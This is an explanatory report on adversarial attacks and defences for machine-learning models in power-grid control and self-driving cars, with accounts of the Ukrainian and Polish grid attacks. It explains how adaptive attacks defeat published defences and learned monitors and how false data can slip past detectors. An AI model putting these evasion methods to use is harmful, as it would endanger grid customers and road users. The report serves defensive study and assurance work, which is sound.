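*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) describes tests on three of the best agents from Learning to Run a Power Network, a contest started by the French grid operator RTE. Two of the agents had won contests in 2020 and one had come third. An adversary could disconnect a line every 50 five-minute steps, or about every four hours, in scenarios of up to 864 steps (three days). Some adversaries chose lines at random or favored heavily loaded ones, while another learned which disconnections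 did the most damage. According to *Data Poisoning* (2024), retraining a winning agent against the learned adversary made it more resilient.

In these attacks, the line really is disconnected and the agent receives correct readings, so they are not adversarial examples. The training prepares an agent for storms and sabotage, but not necessarily for false measurements.

In the three-bus grid from the previous section, bus 1 supplies 30 megawatts to bus 3, partly over line 1–3 and partly through bus 2. Suppose each line can carry 25 megawatts, and an attacker lowers the readings of lines 1–3 and 2–3 by 6 megawatts each, a change that passes the bad data test. An agent must then decide whether line 1–3 can go out of service for maintenance. According to the false readings, the other two lines would carry 24 and 18 megawatts, so disconnecting line 1–3 looks safe. In reality both would carry 30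 megawatts, 20% above their limit. If protective equipment then disconnected either one, bus 3 would lose its supply.

A person relying on the same false readings could make the same mistake, but an agent acting alone would make it faster and give no one a chance to object. A separate rule that checked each action would help only if it used measurements the attacker had not altered.

### Intrusion detection in substations

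An intrusion detector raises an alarm when network traffic looks abnormal. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, built one using a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It uses network traffic and electrical measurements to classify each half-second window as normal operation or one of five types of attack.

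Part of the detector's apparent accuracy came from how it was tested. The average F1 score was 0.96 when the researchers shuffled the windows before splitting them into training and test data, but 0.88 when they trained on earlier windows and tested on later ones. Shuffling puts nearly identical neighbouring windows into both sets, so the detector is partly tested on near-copies of its training data.

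An adaptive attack reduced the score to 0.67, and a stronger version to 0.34. Both attacks changed the numbers the detector computes from the traffic, not the traffic itself, and Hoque and colleagues say they would not be feasible on a real grid. So they also tested an attack that satisfied the physical equations of a 14-bus grid, and found the same pattern of weakness.

An attack detector showed a simpler weakness on recorded traffic that used IEC 104, a common protocol between control rooms and substations. It caught 87% to 98% of attacks that changed the structure of the traffic, such as those with unusual types of message, but only 11% to 35% of attacks that changed just the values inside otherwise normal messages. It missed most of the latter because it used message types and timing as input, but not the reported values. Hardening the model cannot fix this because the model never receives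 those values. An attacker who wants to feed false values to a forecasting or stability model would not need an adversarial example to get past such a detector.

Hoque and colleagues use SHAP, an explanation tool that ranks features by how much they contributed to a decision. Engineers can use the ranking to check an alarm, but an attacker could also use it to choose which features to change first. Chao and colleagues' attack on forecasts suggests how much such a ranking could help. The attack ranked the weather inputs by gradient and changed only the top ten, yet it increased the forecasting error about 2.4 times as much as ordinary projected gradient descent on one model and 3.4 times as much on another. A utility should therefore protect a detector's explanations as carefully as the detector itself.

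### Which of these models are in service

Forecasting is the most established of the four uses. In 2019, Chen, Tan and Zhang described neural networks as well adopted for short-term demand forecasting and named SAS and Itron as companies that sell forecasting as a service. Learned weather models followed, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model operationally in February 2025. Demand forecasts are only advisory, since software turns them into schedules that operators can change. However, nobody can check a forecast against actual demand until the forecast period arrives.

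The decision-tree toolbox mentioned earlier, for the European transmission system, is closer to practice in stability assessment than QSTAformer, which its developers tested only on a simulated 39-bus grid. The line-switching agents come from a contest and also ran in simulation. Intrusion detectors normally alert people, and Hoque and colleagues suggest checking the physical measurements when a detector's result is uncertain.

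None of these studies documents a learned model that switches lines or disconnects customers on a public grid without human approval, so the most serious consequences described above are projections from simulations. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no such model exists, because utilities publish little about their control-room software.

### How real attacks on grids worked

Attackers have caused power cuts without fooling any learned model. In December 2015, intruders took over operators' control software in western Ukraine and opened circuit breakers remotely. They also used malware to wipe computers, which made recovery harder. About 230,000 people lost power for four to six hours, according to The Hacker News' *New DynoWiper Malware Used in Attempted Sandworm Attack on Polish Power Sector* (2026). A year later, attackers cut power in part of Kyiv with malware that could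 itself send commands to breakers.

The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 was broader. The Hacker News' *CERT Polska Details Coordinated Cyber Attacks on 30+ Wind and Solar Farms* (2026) summarises the findings of the country's computer emergency response team. The attackers damaged controller software at more than 30 wind and solar farms and deleted system files. The farms kept producing electricity, but grid operators lost contact with them. Telepolis' *Cyberatak na polską energetykę* adds that many of the devices the intruders entered through still had default passwords and no two-factor authentication.

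The attackers also broke into the network of a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. They had been in the network since March 2025, stealing data and gaining wider access. On the day of the attack, they tried to run data-wiping malware on more than 100 computers, but security software blocked it.

Early statements called the whole attack unsuccessful, but in August Money.pl's *Tak zatrzymali turbinę w polskiej elektrociepłowni. Pierwszy taki atak. Jest raport* (2026) reported that the attackers had stopped a turbine at another plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Through APN* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the attackers reached the plant's control network through a private mobile data connection.

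Investigators disagree about who was responsible for the attack. CERT Polska linked it to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, and in July 2026 the UK and the EU did the same, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026). The security companies ESET and Dragos had instead named Sandworm, the group behind the 2015 attack in Ukraine.

None of these accounts mentions an adversarial example or an attack on a learned model. But CERT Polska suspects that the attackers in Poland used a language model to write some of the wiping software deployed against a manufacturing company on the same day.

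### Why an intruder might bother with small false inputs

These cases support the earlier objection that an intruder with access has simpler options than fooling a learned model. The group that broke into the Polish heat plant had about nine months to study the plant's systems and chose to wipe them.

A common argument is that crude attacks are detected at once, whereas small false inputs may do damage for much longer. Hoque and colleagues found some evidence for this on a simulated 118-bus grid, where they let false data shift the estimated state a little further at each step. When the shift was 0.02 degrees per step, a test for sudden changes detected 14% of the attacks. A second test, which checks whether the estimated state fits the normal pattern across the whole grid, detected 48%. At 0.05 degrees per step, the second test detected every attack.

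Staying unnoticed limits the damage an attack can do, however. In Kortmann and Cramer's study, perturbations that were hard to notice reduced the factories' gains by only about a tenth. Such an attack might suit someone who wants to profit from electricity prices or slowly raise a rival's costs, but it is poorly suited to attackers like those in Ukraine and Poland, who wanted immediate and visible damage.

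The objection is also weaker where the attacker does not need to break in. An attacker could falsify outside weather data without being able to open a breaker. Forecasting is therefore the most plausible of the four uses for a purely adversarial attack to target. An attacker must usually alter grid measurements to mislead a stability model or a switching agent, and someone with that much access may well be able to cause harm more directly.

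Fooling an intrusion detector can help a crude attack succeed. At the large Polish heat plant, security software stopped the wiper after every earlier barrier had failed. It is unclear from the published accounts whether that software used a learned model. If it did, an adversarial example that got the wiper past it could have mattered more than any false measurement.

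## Training, certifying and monitoring models against adversarial inputs

An attacker who can alter a model's inputs still fails if the model gives the right output or another component catches the error in time. Developers can train a model on adversarial examples, prove that perturbations of a stated kind cannot change its output, or monitor it in operation and switch to a simpler system when it seems to go wrong. Much of the evidence for these defenses comes from small photographs, so it only partly applies to street scenes and meter readings.

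### Adversarial training

In ordinary training, a developer adjusts the model's weights θ until the average loss on the training examples is small. In the version that Mądry and colleagues formulated, the developer makes the loss small for the worst perturbation of each example:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over d in S of J(θ, x + d, y) ].

The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is the training. The developer takes a batch of training pictures, runs projected gradient descent on each, adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered pictures correctly, and moves on to the next batch. The attack has to start again for each batch because the weights have changed. With ten attack steps per picture, a common setting, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits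 via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

In the earlier linear model, the 10,000 weights of 0.01 add up to 100 in absolute size, so a budget of 0.02 lowers the score by 2.0. A model that used only 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, would have a sum of 10 and lose only 0.2. Adversarial training pushes the model towards the second set of weights. But that model doesn't use any of the information in the other 9,900 inputs, so it may make more mistakes on unaltered data.

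The public leaderboard RobustBench measures both effects. In its best-known table, which uses CIFAR-10, the attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The score under attack is the share of pictures the model still labels correctly against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks. In April 2026 the leading model, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained, classified 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly and 73.71% under attack. An ordinary model on the same list scored 94.78% and 0%. The model that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 scores 44.04% under attack, so robustness has improved since then, but the leading entry dates from 2024. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best score under attack is 42.66%.

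The leading model seems to lose only about one percentage point of ordinary accuracy, but it is much larger than the ordinary model on the list and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes a fairer comparison between 186 hardened models and ordinary ones. The table gives the averages.

| Task and budget | Hardened models | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Points lost, same or similar architecture | Points lost, best ordinary model |
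|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

For about half of the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used the figure for a related one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 accuracy loss falls to 14.0 points. The ImageNet figures are probably the better guide to how much accuracy a carmaker would have to give up, because they come from larger photographs and use exact matches throughout.

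More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. Extrapolating from many training runs, Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching that level with current methods would take 25,000 of today's graphics processors about 3,000 years. In a small study, people also labelled about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly. The attacks had changed the other pictures so much that the original labels no longer fitted.

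Adversarial training also works on grid models, though unevenly. On the 118-bus test grid, Li, Yang and colleagues found that it raised the training time of a false-data detector from 10 to 650 seconds, mainly because each perturbation has to satisfy the physical equations. Overall accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. When the attacker controlled 90 of the 186 readings, adversarial training raised the detection rate for adversarial attacks from between 4% and 13% to between 62% and 69%. When the attacker controlled 75 readings, the detector still caught no more than 15% of them after adversarial training.

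Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because projected gradient descent only approximates the inner maximum. It does give measured resistance to white-box attacks within the perturbation budget used in training. That resistance may disappear outside the budget, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it does not carry over from one kind of perturbation to another. A model trained against faint changes to every pixel has therefore not been trained to resist a sticker that completely changes a few pixels.

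### Why defences passed their own tests and later failed

Most other proposed defences did worse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences, all meant to withstand white-box attacks, that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven worked by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient, which hid adversarial examples from the usual search but did not remove them. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

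A defence might round every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to alter the image. But the rounded image looks much like the original, so the attacker can use the real rounding step to compute the model's output, then compute the gradient as if rounding left the pixels unchanged. The resulting direction is slightly wrong at each step, but accurate enough for the attack to work over many steps.

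Other defences alter the input at random, so the gradient changes each time. Attackers respond by averaging the gradient over many random draws. This method, called expectation over transformations, is also used to make a printed pattern work from several angles. One such defence randomly resized and padded each picture, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% under the averaging attack.

This result matters for power grids because the random padding of Li, Yang and colleagues, described earlier, took its inspiration from that very defence. They insert zeros at random places around the m meter readings to make an input of length P, and reckon that the detector should ideally catch a share of

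1 − 1 / (P − m + 1)

of adversarial attacks. With 186 readings padded to 190 there are five possible positions, which gives 80%. The formula assumes that a perturbation works for only one position. An attacker who averaged over all five would be looking for a perturbation that works for every one of them. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect such an attack to cost more effort and to do less damage. A follow-up, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid*, extended the padding to grids of up to 300 buses, but tested it with three kinds of added noise, none of which followed the gradient of the padded model. Until someone tries the averaging attack, the good results for padding say little about a capable intruder.

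Researchers responded to such failures by testing their defences against adaptive attackers, and by 2020 nearly all of them did. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to get around all 13 recent defences they examined, almost all of which had passed an adaptive test. The original researchers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that measured success poorly, so even a perfect search could have failed to produce a wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own.

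The leaderboard shows the same pattern. One defence keeps only the largest few values in each layer of the network, which makes the output change abruptly and the gradient unreliable. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%, and a longer run that included a black-box attack reduced it to 7.40%. A more recent entry adds a component, MeanSparse, to the leading model. AutoAttack put its robust accuracy at 75.28%, which would be the record, and Bunzel's comparison uses that figure. An attack that replaced the problematic part of the gradient with an approximation reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below the score of the same model without MeanSparse. RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit such attacks because AutoAttack can overestimate robustness.

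Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list several warning signs that readers can spot in published results without rerunning the experiments. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, and a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Every attack should succeed if the perturbation has no size limit, because the attacker could replace the input entirely. When a result breaks one of these rules, the attack was probably too weak to test the defence.

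An adaptive test covers only the attacks that the testers thought of, so it gives an upper limit on a model's robustness, which can only fall as attackers improve. Ruling out every attack within a given perturbation budget requires a proof.

### Randomised smoothing

Random noise can support such a proof if the developer uses it to define the model's output instead of to confuse the attacker. RobustBench generally excludes defences with random components but makes an exception for those with a provable guarantee, such as randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard version of this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, classifies the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. The smoothed model outputs the most common label.

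Suppose there are two classes and the winning one comes up with probability p. No perturbation with an L2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then change the output. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function: it tells how many standard deviations above the mean a value must lie to exceed a share p of all values. A perturbation moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is a flat surface and the perturbation heads straight towards it. After a move of length r, the winning class has a probability of

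Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which reaches one half exactly when r = R. Any other boundary is at least as favourable to the defender, so the guarantee holds for every network, whatever its size or design. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16.

The developer can't know p exactly, so they estimate a lower limit from the samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is 1.91. The radius therefore grows by only about 55% for 100 times as much computation. Even 1,000 copies per frame would require 30,000 runs of the network per second for a camera that records 30 frames per second.

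The radius is smaller than it sounds. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. A perturbation of size 1.16 spread evenly over them changes each by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness step out of 255. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* states more generally that the certified radius is typically smaller than a change people cannot see.

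Now take a sticker that changes 5% of the values by 0.5 each. Its size is

0.5 · √(0.05 · 150,528) ≈ 43,

or 37 times the radius. A perturbation that changes values by 0.5 stays inside the guarantee only if it touches at most five of them, fewer than two full pixels. To cover the sticker at the same p, the developer would need noise with a standard deviation of almost 19, which would drown a picture whose values run from 0 to 1.

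The noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified the correct label for 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5.

Grid readings are fewer, which helps, but the noise is still a problem. In the three-bus example, an attacker had to cut the false shift from 0.06 to 0.025 on two meters to evade a learned detector, a perturbation of size 0.05. Adding noise of 0.01, the meters' typical error, would give a certified radius of 0.023 at p = 0.99. To cover the attack, the operator would have to add noise more than twice as large as the meters' own error to every reading, which would make small false shifts harder to detect.

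Within its radius, smoothing's guarantee holds against any attacker, including one who knows the model, the defence and the amount of noise. The guarantee is only that the output stays the same, even if it was wrong to begin with, and it does not cover larger changes that people overlook. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, cites the "Shadow Attack" on certified defences. The attack does not contradict the proof because its smooth changes of colour and shade are large in L2, though hardly noticeable.

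### Guarantees against patches

Certified defences for patches set no limit on how much a pixel may change and instead limit the area that the attacker can alter.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, classify an image many times, each time from one narrow vertical band with the rest hidden, and count the votes. In an image 224 pixels wide, with 25-pixel bands that start at every column and wrap around the edge, a patch 32 pixels square (2% of the area) can touch at most 32 + 25 − 1 = 56 of the 224 bands. In the worst case, it moves all 56 votes from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 112. If the winner leads by more than that, say by 170 votes to 54, no patch of this size can change the result, wherever it is and whatever is printed on it. The drawback is that each vote comes from a band that may show only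 a small part of the object.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) slides a blank mask over the image, leaving most of it visible. The mask positions are chosen so that at least one covers the adversarial patch wherever it is, provided the patch is of the assumed size. If the model gives the same label for every position, the method outputs that label. If one position leads to a different label, the method keeps that mask in place, adds a second mask at each position in turn, and accepts the different label only if it stays the same every time.

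If the model labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, a patch cannot make PatchCleanser return the wrong label. Any pair that includes the mask over the patch leaves only clean pixels visible, so the model gives the correct label and a wrong one cannot survive the second round. With 36 mask positions, there are 630 pairs to check. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of unaltered images correctly and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. These figures are much better than those for smoothing, and they apply to an attack that someone can carry out at the roadside.

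The two percentages come from test images with known labels. On the road, the car has only an image that may have been altered and no label for it, so its software cannot determine whether that image is among the 62%.

The area limit is also hard to apply in traffic, because a sticker fills more of the frame as the car approaches. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sticker 60 centimetres square fills 0.2% of a full high-definition frame from 10 metres away and more than 4% from 2 metres. If the software crops the image to the sign first, as in the stop-sign study, stickers can cover far more than 2% of what the classifier receives. The stickers in that study were also separate pieces, whereas the guarantee described here covers only one. Detectors are harder to protect because they have to find objects as well as label them. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) extends masking to detectors for attacks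 that hide objects, but not for attacks that create false ones.

A patch certificate protects against a white-box attacker who can print anything on one area of limited size. It does not cover vehicle-wide camouflage, light projected over a large area, or posters that a detector mistakes for signs. Such a poster is a separate object in the scene, and masking it out would also mask out real signs.

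### Formal verification

In formal verification, an engineer describes a set of inputs and proves that the network's output is acceptable for every input in the set. The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers.

Consider a small network that judges whether a grid is secure from two scaled line flows, a and b, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units,

h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a − b),

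and a score of h₁ − h₂ + 0.5, where a positive score means "secure". The range of h₁ is 0 to 2 and that of h₂ is 0 to 1, so the score must lie between −0.5 and 2.5. This does not prove that the score is always positive. The trouble is that the method treats the two units as independent, although h₁ cannot be 0 while h₂ is 1.

The engineer can resolve this by considering two cases. If a is at least b, the second unit is active and the score is 2b + 0.5. If a is smaller than b, the second unit is off and the score is a + b + 0.5. The score is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the network outputs "secure" for every input in the set.

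Each unit whose state is uncertain can double the number of cases. A network with three layers of 50 such units has up to 2¹⁵⁰ cases, far too many to check one by one. Verification software avoids checking most of them by finding bounds that settle many cases at once, but its run time still grows exponentially in the worst case and is hard to predict.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis applied this approach to power grids in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019). They wrote the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which yes-or-no variables record which units are active. The solver either proves that every input in a region gets the same label or returns an adversarial example. They tested it on models that judge whether a grid is secure or stable, using test grids with 9, 14 and 162 buses.

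*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), which Qu and Low co-wrote, calculates the largest error a neural network can make when predicting the cheapest generator settings, on grids of up to 300 buses. The proven worst-case errors were up to ten times as large as any found by testing on sampled inputs, which is a strong argument against relying on test sets alone. Training on a wider range of demand than the network would face in service reduced the worst errors, which lay at the edge of the training range. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis extended the method to the nonlinear AC equations on grids of up to 200 buses. Nellikkath, Tanneau and colleagues (2024) say that the mixed-integer approach scales poorly to large grids and more complex networks, and propose a faster algorithm for them.

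Image models are harder to verify. In *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks for Enhanced Traffic Sign Recognition*, Postovan and Eraşcu (2023) set verification problems for networks that recognise traffic signs. The networks had 0.9 to 1.7 million parameters and took small pictures with about 2,700 to 12,000 values as input. In an international competition with a limit of eight minutes per problem, four of the seven tools could handle these networks, and they solved between 6 and 36 of the 45 problems. Some tools also gave wrong answers. Each problem covered only small changes to one cropped picture of one sign, so solving all 45 would still fall far short of verifying a car's perception.

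Developers can train a network to be easy to verify, but it then performs badly. RobustBench includes one such model, a five-layer network for CIFAR-10. It labels 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, and its robust accuracy is provably at least 32.24%. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. No other entry's robust accuracy is known as precisely, but most entries are more accurate under attack than this model is on unaltered pictures.

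Grid models are better suited to verification than image models, partly because their inputs are smaller and partly because an engineer can specify which inputs matter: each generator produces between zero and its rated output, demand at each bus stays within a forecast range, and the flows obey the power flow equations. The equations also give the right answer for each input, so the proof can compare the neural network's output with that answer. No formula describes all images that show a stop sign, including faded, snow-covered and harmlessly defaced ones, and the right answer depends on what people would see. Verifiers of image models therefore check only versions of a known picture in which each pixel stays close to its original value. Even changes this small may make the original label wrong, as Bartoldson and colleagues' study of human viewers showed.

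Verification covers every attacker, whatever they know, as long as the input stays in the stated set. For grids, the important gap lies inside that set, because false data of the form Hc also satisfy the power flow equations. A verified stability model would correctly assess the stability of the false state, but the false data would still mislead the operator. The proof also applies to only one set of weights and one grid layout, so retraining the model or switching a line can invalidate it.

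### Runtime monitors and false alarms

A runtime monitor checks a model as it runs and may look for unusual inputs, such as readings unlike those used in training, or for implausible outputs. The residual test, the comparison of camera and LiDAR data, and the AD² detector for camera attacks are all runtime monitors.

Monitors that are learned models have a poor record against adaptive attackers. In an early study, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) documents an attack on a detector that relies on traps for attackers planted in the model. The attack took two and a half hours, from the first look at the code to the final break. For power grids, Li, Yang and colleagues tried to train a second network to distinguish adversarial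 false data from ordinary false data, but the training did not converge.

Alarms are hard to interpret when attacks are rare, even if the attacker does not adapt to the detector. Li, Yang and colleagues' unhardened detector caught 98.6% of ordinary false data and was 98.9% accurate on data with roughly equal numbers of genuine and false readings, so it must have raised a false alarm on about 0.8% of the genuine ones. A control room that receives a new set of readings every four seconds would get about 170 false alarms a day.

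Suppose an intruder falsifies the readings for one hour in a year. In that hour, the detector checks 900 sets of readings and flags 887. Over the rest of the year, it flags about 63,000 unaltered sets. Although the detector classifies 99% of sets correctly, only 1.4% of its alarms are real, and operators who investigated each one would soon stop.

If false alarms were independent, a stricter rule under which the control room reacts only to five alarms in a row would produce less than one false warning in a thousand years. The hour of false data would still set off the alarm almost immediately. But real false alarms are not independent, because an unusual pattern of demand can last all afternoon and flag hundreds of sets in succession.

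The stricter rule also makes an adversarial attack easier to hide. In the most successful attacks that Li, Yang and colleagues ran, the detector caught only 0.9% of the perturbed readings. The operator would see about eight alarms during the hour of the attack, compared with seven in a normal hour, and no rule for counting alarms can reliably distinguish the two. The hardened detector catches more perturbed readings, but it misclassifies 3.5% of all readings. If its error rate is the same for genuine and false readings, the control room would get about 750 false alarms a day instead of 170.

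A monitor on its own guarantees at most a false alarm rate, and only while conditions resemble those in which the developer set that rate. It is useful against accidental faults and attackers who do not know about it. Its value against an adaptive attacker depends on whether it uses information that the attacker cannot change.

### What happens after the alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if something else can take over. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) described the Simplex architecture, which engineers still use. A complex controller runs the system most of the time, while a simple one that engineers can verify completely stands by. A switching rule hands over control before the system reaches a state in which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe.

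For a car, the switching rule might compare the distance to the nearest LiDAR obstacle with the braking distance, and the simple controller might only brake. As long as the LiDAR detects the obstacle, the car will then not hit it, whatever errors the learned driving model makes. This guarantee is stronger than any that the methods above give for a camera model, because the proof does not depend on the camera model. The drawback is that the car drives more cautiously, as it does with Interfuser's safety controller.

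When a car's perception is no longer reliable, the car can make a minimal-risk stop by pulling over or, failing that, stopping in its lane. False alarms matter more here than in a grid control room. If a monitor checks the cameras ten times a second and gives one false alarm per million checks, it causes one needless stop every 28 hours of driving on average, or about 360 a day for a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day. An attacker can also provoke these stops, and a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard.

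Handing over to a person takes time, so this fallback suits situations that develop slowly. At 60 km/h, a car travels 83 metres in the five seconds that a distracted driver might need to take control. A grid operator has hours to question a strange demand forecast but no time to overrule a stability model during a voltage collapse. The fallback during a collapse has to be automatic, for example a conventional relay that disconnects load when the voltage stays too low.

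The fallback must also have its own source of data. An operator who distrusts a learned model gains little by returning to conventional state estimation, which uses the same meter readings. The low-voltage relay is safer because it measures the voltage at its own location.

Switching from the learned model to a simple, verified controller when independent measurements show danger limits the harm from any attack on the model, including one by an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of it. This protects only against the dangers written into the switching rule. A car that brakes for every obstacle its LiDAR detects may still obey a false speed limit or turn into the wrong street, since neither brings it too close to an obstacle.

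## Safety and security assurance for road vehicles

A simple backup controller can limit the harm when an attacker fools a model, but someone still has to decide whether a particular car is safe enough to sell. Engineering standards set out how manufacturers should find and reduce risks, and vehicle law determines who checks their work. The stop-sign study provides a test case in which the camera works normally but the detector misses a sign that someone has put stickers on.

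The engineering standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but regulators draw on them. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the main international law on vehicle cybersecurity, cites three of them as examples of what approval staff should know.

### A missed sign without a fault

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken connection, a memory error or a programming mistake. The manufacturer rates each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in the relevant situation and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. A driverless car failing to stop at a junction rates at or near the top on all three, so this hazard gets the strictest level, ASIL D. The targets for this level include fewer than one dangerous random failure of the electronics in 100 million hours. A sticker on a stop sign causes no fault, so the camera and computer can meet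 all these targets and still fail to detect the sign.

ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough to be safe. The manufacturer has to look for conditions that could trigger a failure, such as low sun or snow on a sign, and test the car until the remaining risk is acceptable. Stickers on signs are one such condition, because vandals put them there even when they aren't trying to fool a car. The manufacturer should therefore show that the car can handle faded, dirty and partly covered signs.

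ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and its method depends on how often a condition occurs. Suppose one stop sign in 1,000 carries stickers, and the detector misses one in 100 of those signs. The car then misses one sign in 100,000 because of stickers, a rate the manufacturer might accept. An attacker who designs the stickers could raise the miss rate for those signs from 1% to 50%, and could choose the junction where a missed sign would do the most harm.

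### Whether a sticker counts as a cyberattack

ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks. The manufacturer lists possible attacks, rates how much harm each could do and how feasible it is, and decides whether to reduce the risk or accept it. An annex offers a points scheme for rating feasibility, in which more points mean a harder attack. The table applies this scheme to two ways of making the sticker. The ratings are illustrative, and another assessor might choose different ones.

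| Factor | Sticker designed on a public model | Sticker designed on the car's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Skill | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the car | Public: 0 | Strictly confidential: 11 |
| Access to the sign | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 10 | 34 |

A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low. A manufacturer could therefore dismiss the sticker if it considers only white-box attacks, but would have to take it seriously if it also considers transfer attacks. The points measure the attacker's effort but not the chance of success. When researchers tested stickers designed on public models against four production cars, 28 of 30 combinations failed.

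Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it and covers almost any vehicle with an electronic control unit. It defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Read strictly, this definition excludes a sticker on the road, which touches no component of the car. But the manufacturer must assess every threat in the regulation's annex "as well as any other relevant risk". The annex includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. Like the magnet, a sticker lets an attacker change what a working sensor measures, although it acts on the road rather than the car.

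The annex mentions neither altered signs nor adversarial examples. For manipulated sensors, it prescribes preventing and detecting unauthorised access, which does not protect against signs altered on a public street. It suggests a more useful measure, comparing data from several sources, but only against tampering with the car's monitoring records.

To get approval, the manufacturer must document its risk assessment, countermeasures and tests. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the countermeasures, concentrating on risks that the assessment rated high. For example, it might test the countermeasure against stickers that fool the vehicle's vision system if the manufacturer rated that risk high, but if the assessment left the risk out, the authority would have to argue that it was a "relevant risk".

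Regulation 155 sets no pass mark for tests with altered road signs. Each approval authority chooses its own minimum performance levels and shares them with other authorities through a secure database, so an authority may already have an unpublished threshold for these tests.

### AI standards and adversarial examples

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts road-vehicle safety standards to machine learning. To address the risk of a sticker on a road sign, the developer would set a robustness requirement for the sign detector, collect training and test images that include altered signs, and argue that the results are sufficient. The developer also chooses how to measure robustness and what level to require.

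UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use. The standard lists many hazards and design questions that the argument should address, and an independent assessor checks the safety case. UL 4600 doesn't set a minimum driving performance, so a company could comply by explaining convincingly why adversarial stickers are not a serious danger, without testing any.

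Some official texts mention adversarial attacks. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, has a section on adversarial and malicious inputs, but technical reports contain no binding requirements. The voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, lists altered road signs among the sensor risks that manufacturers should consider. The EU AI Act mentions adversarial examples, but its requirements for high-risk systems apply to type-approved vehicles mainly through vehicle-specific legislation.

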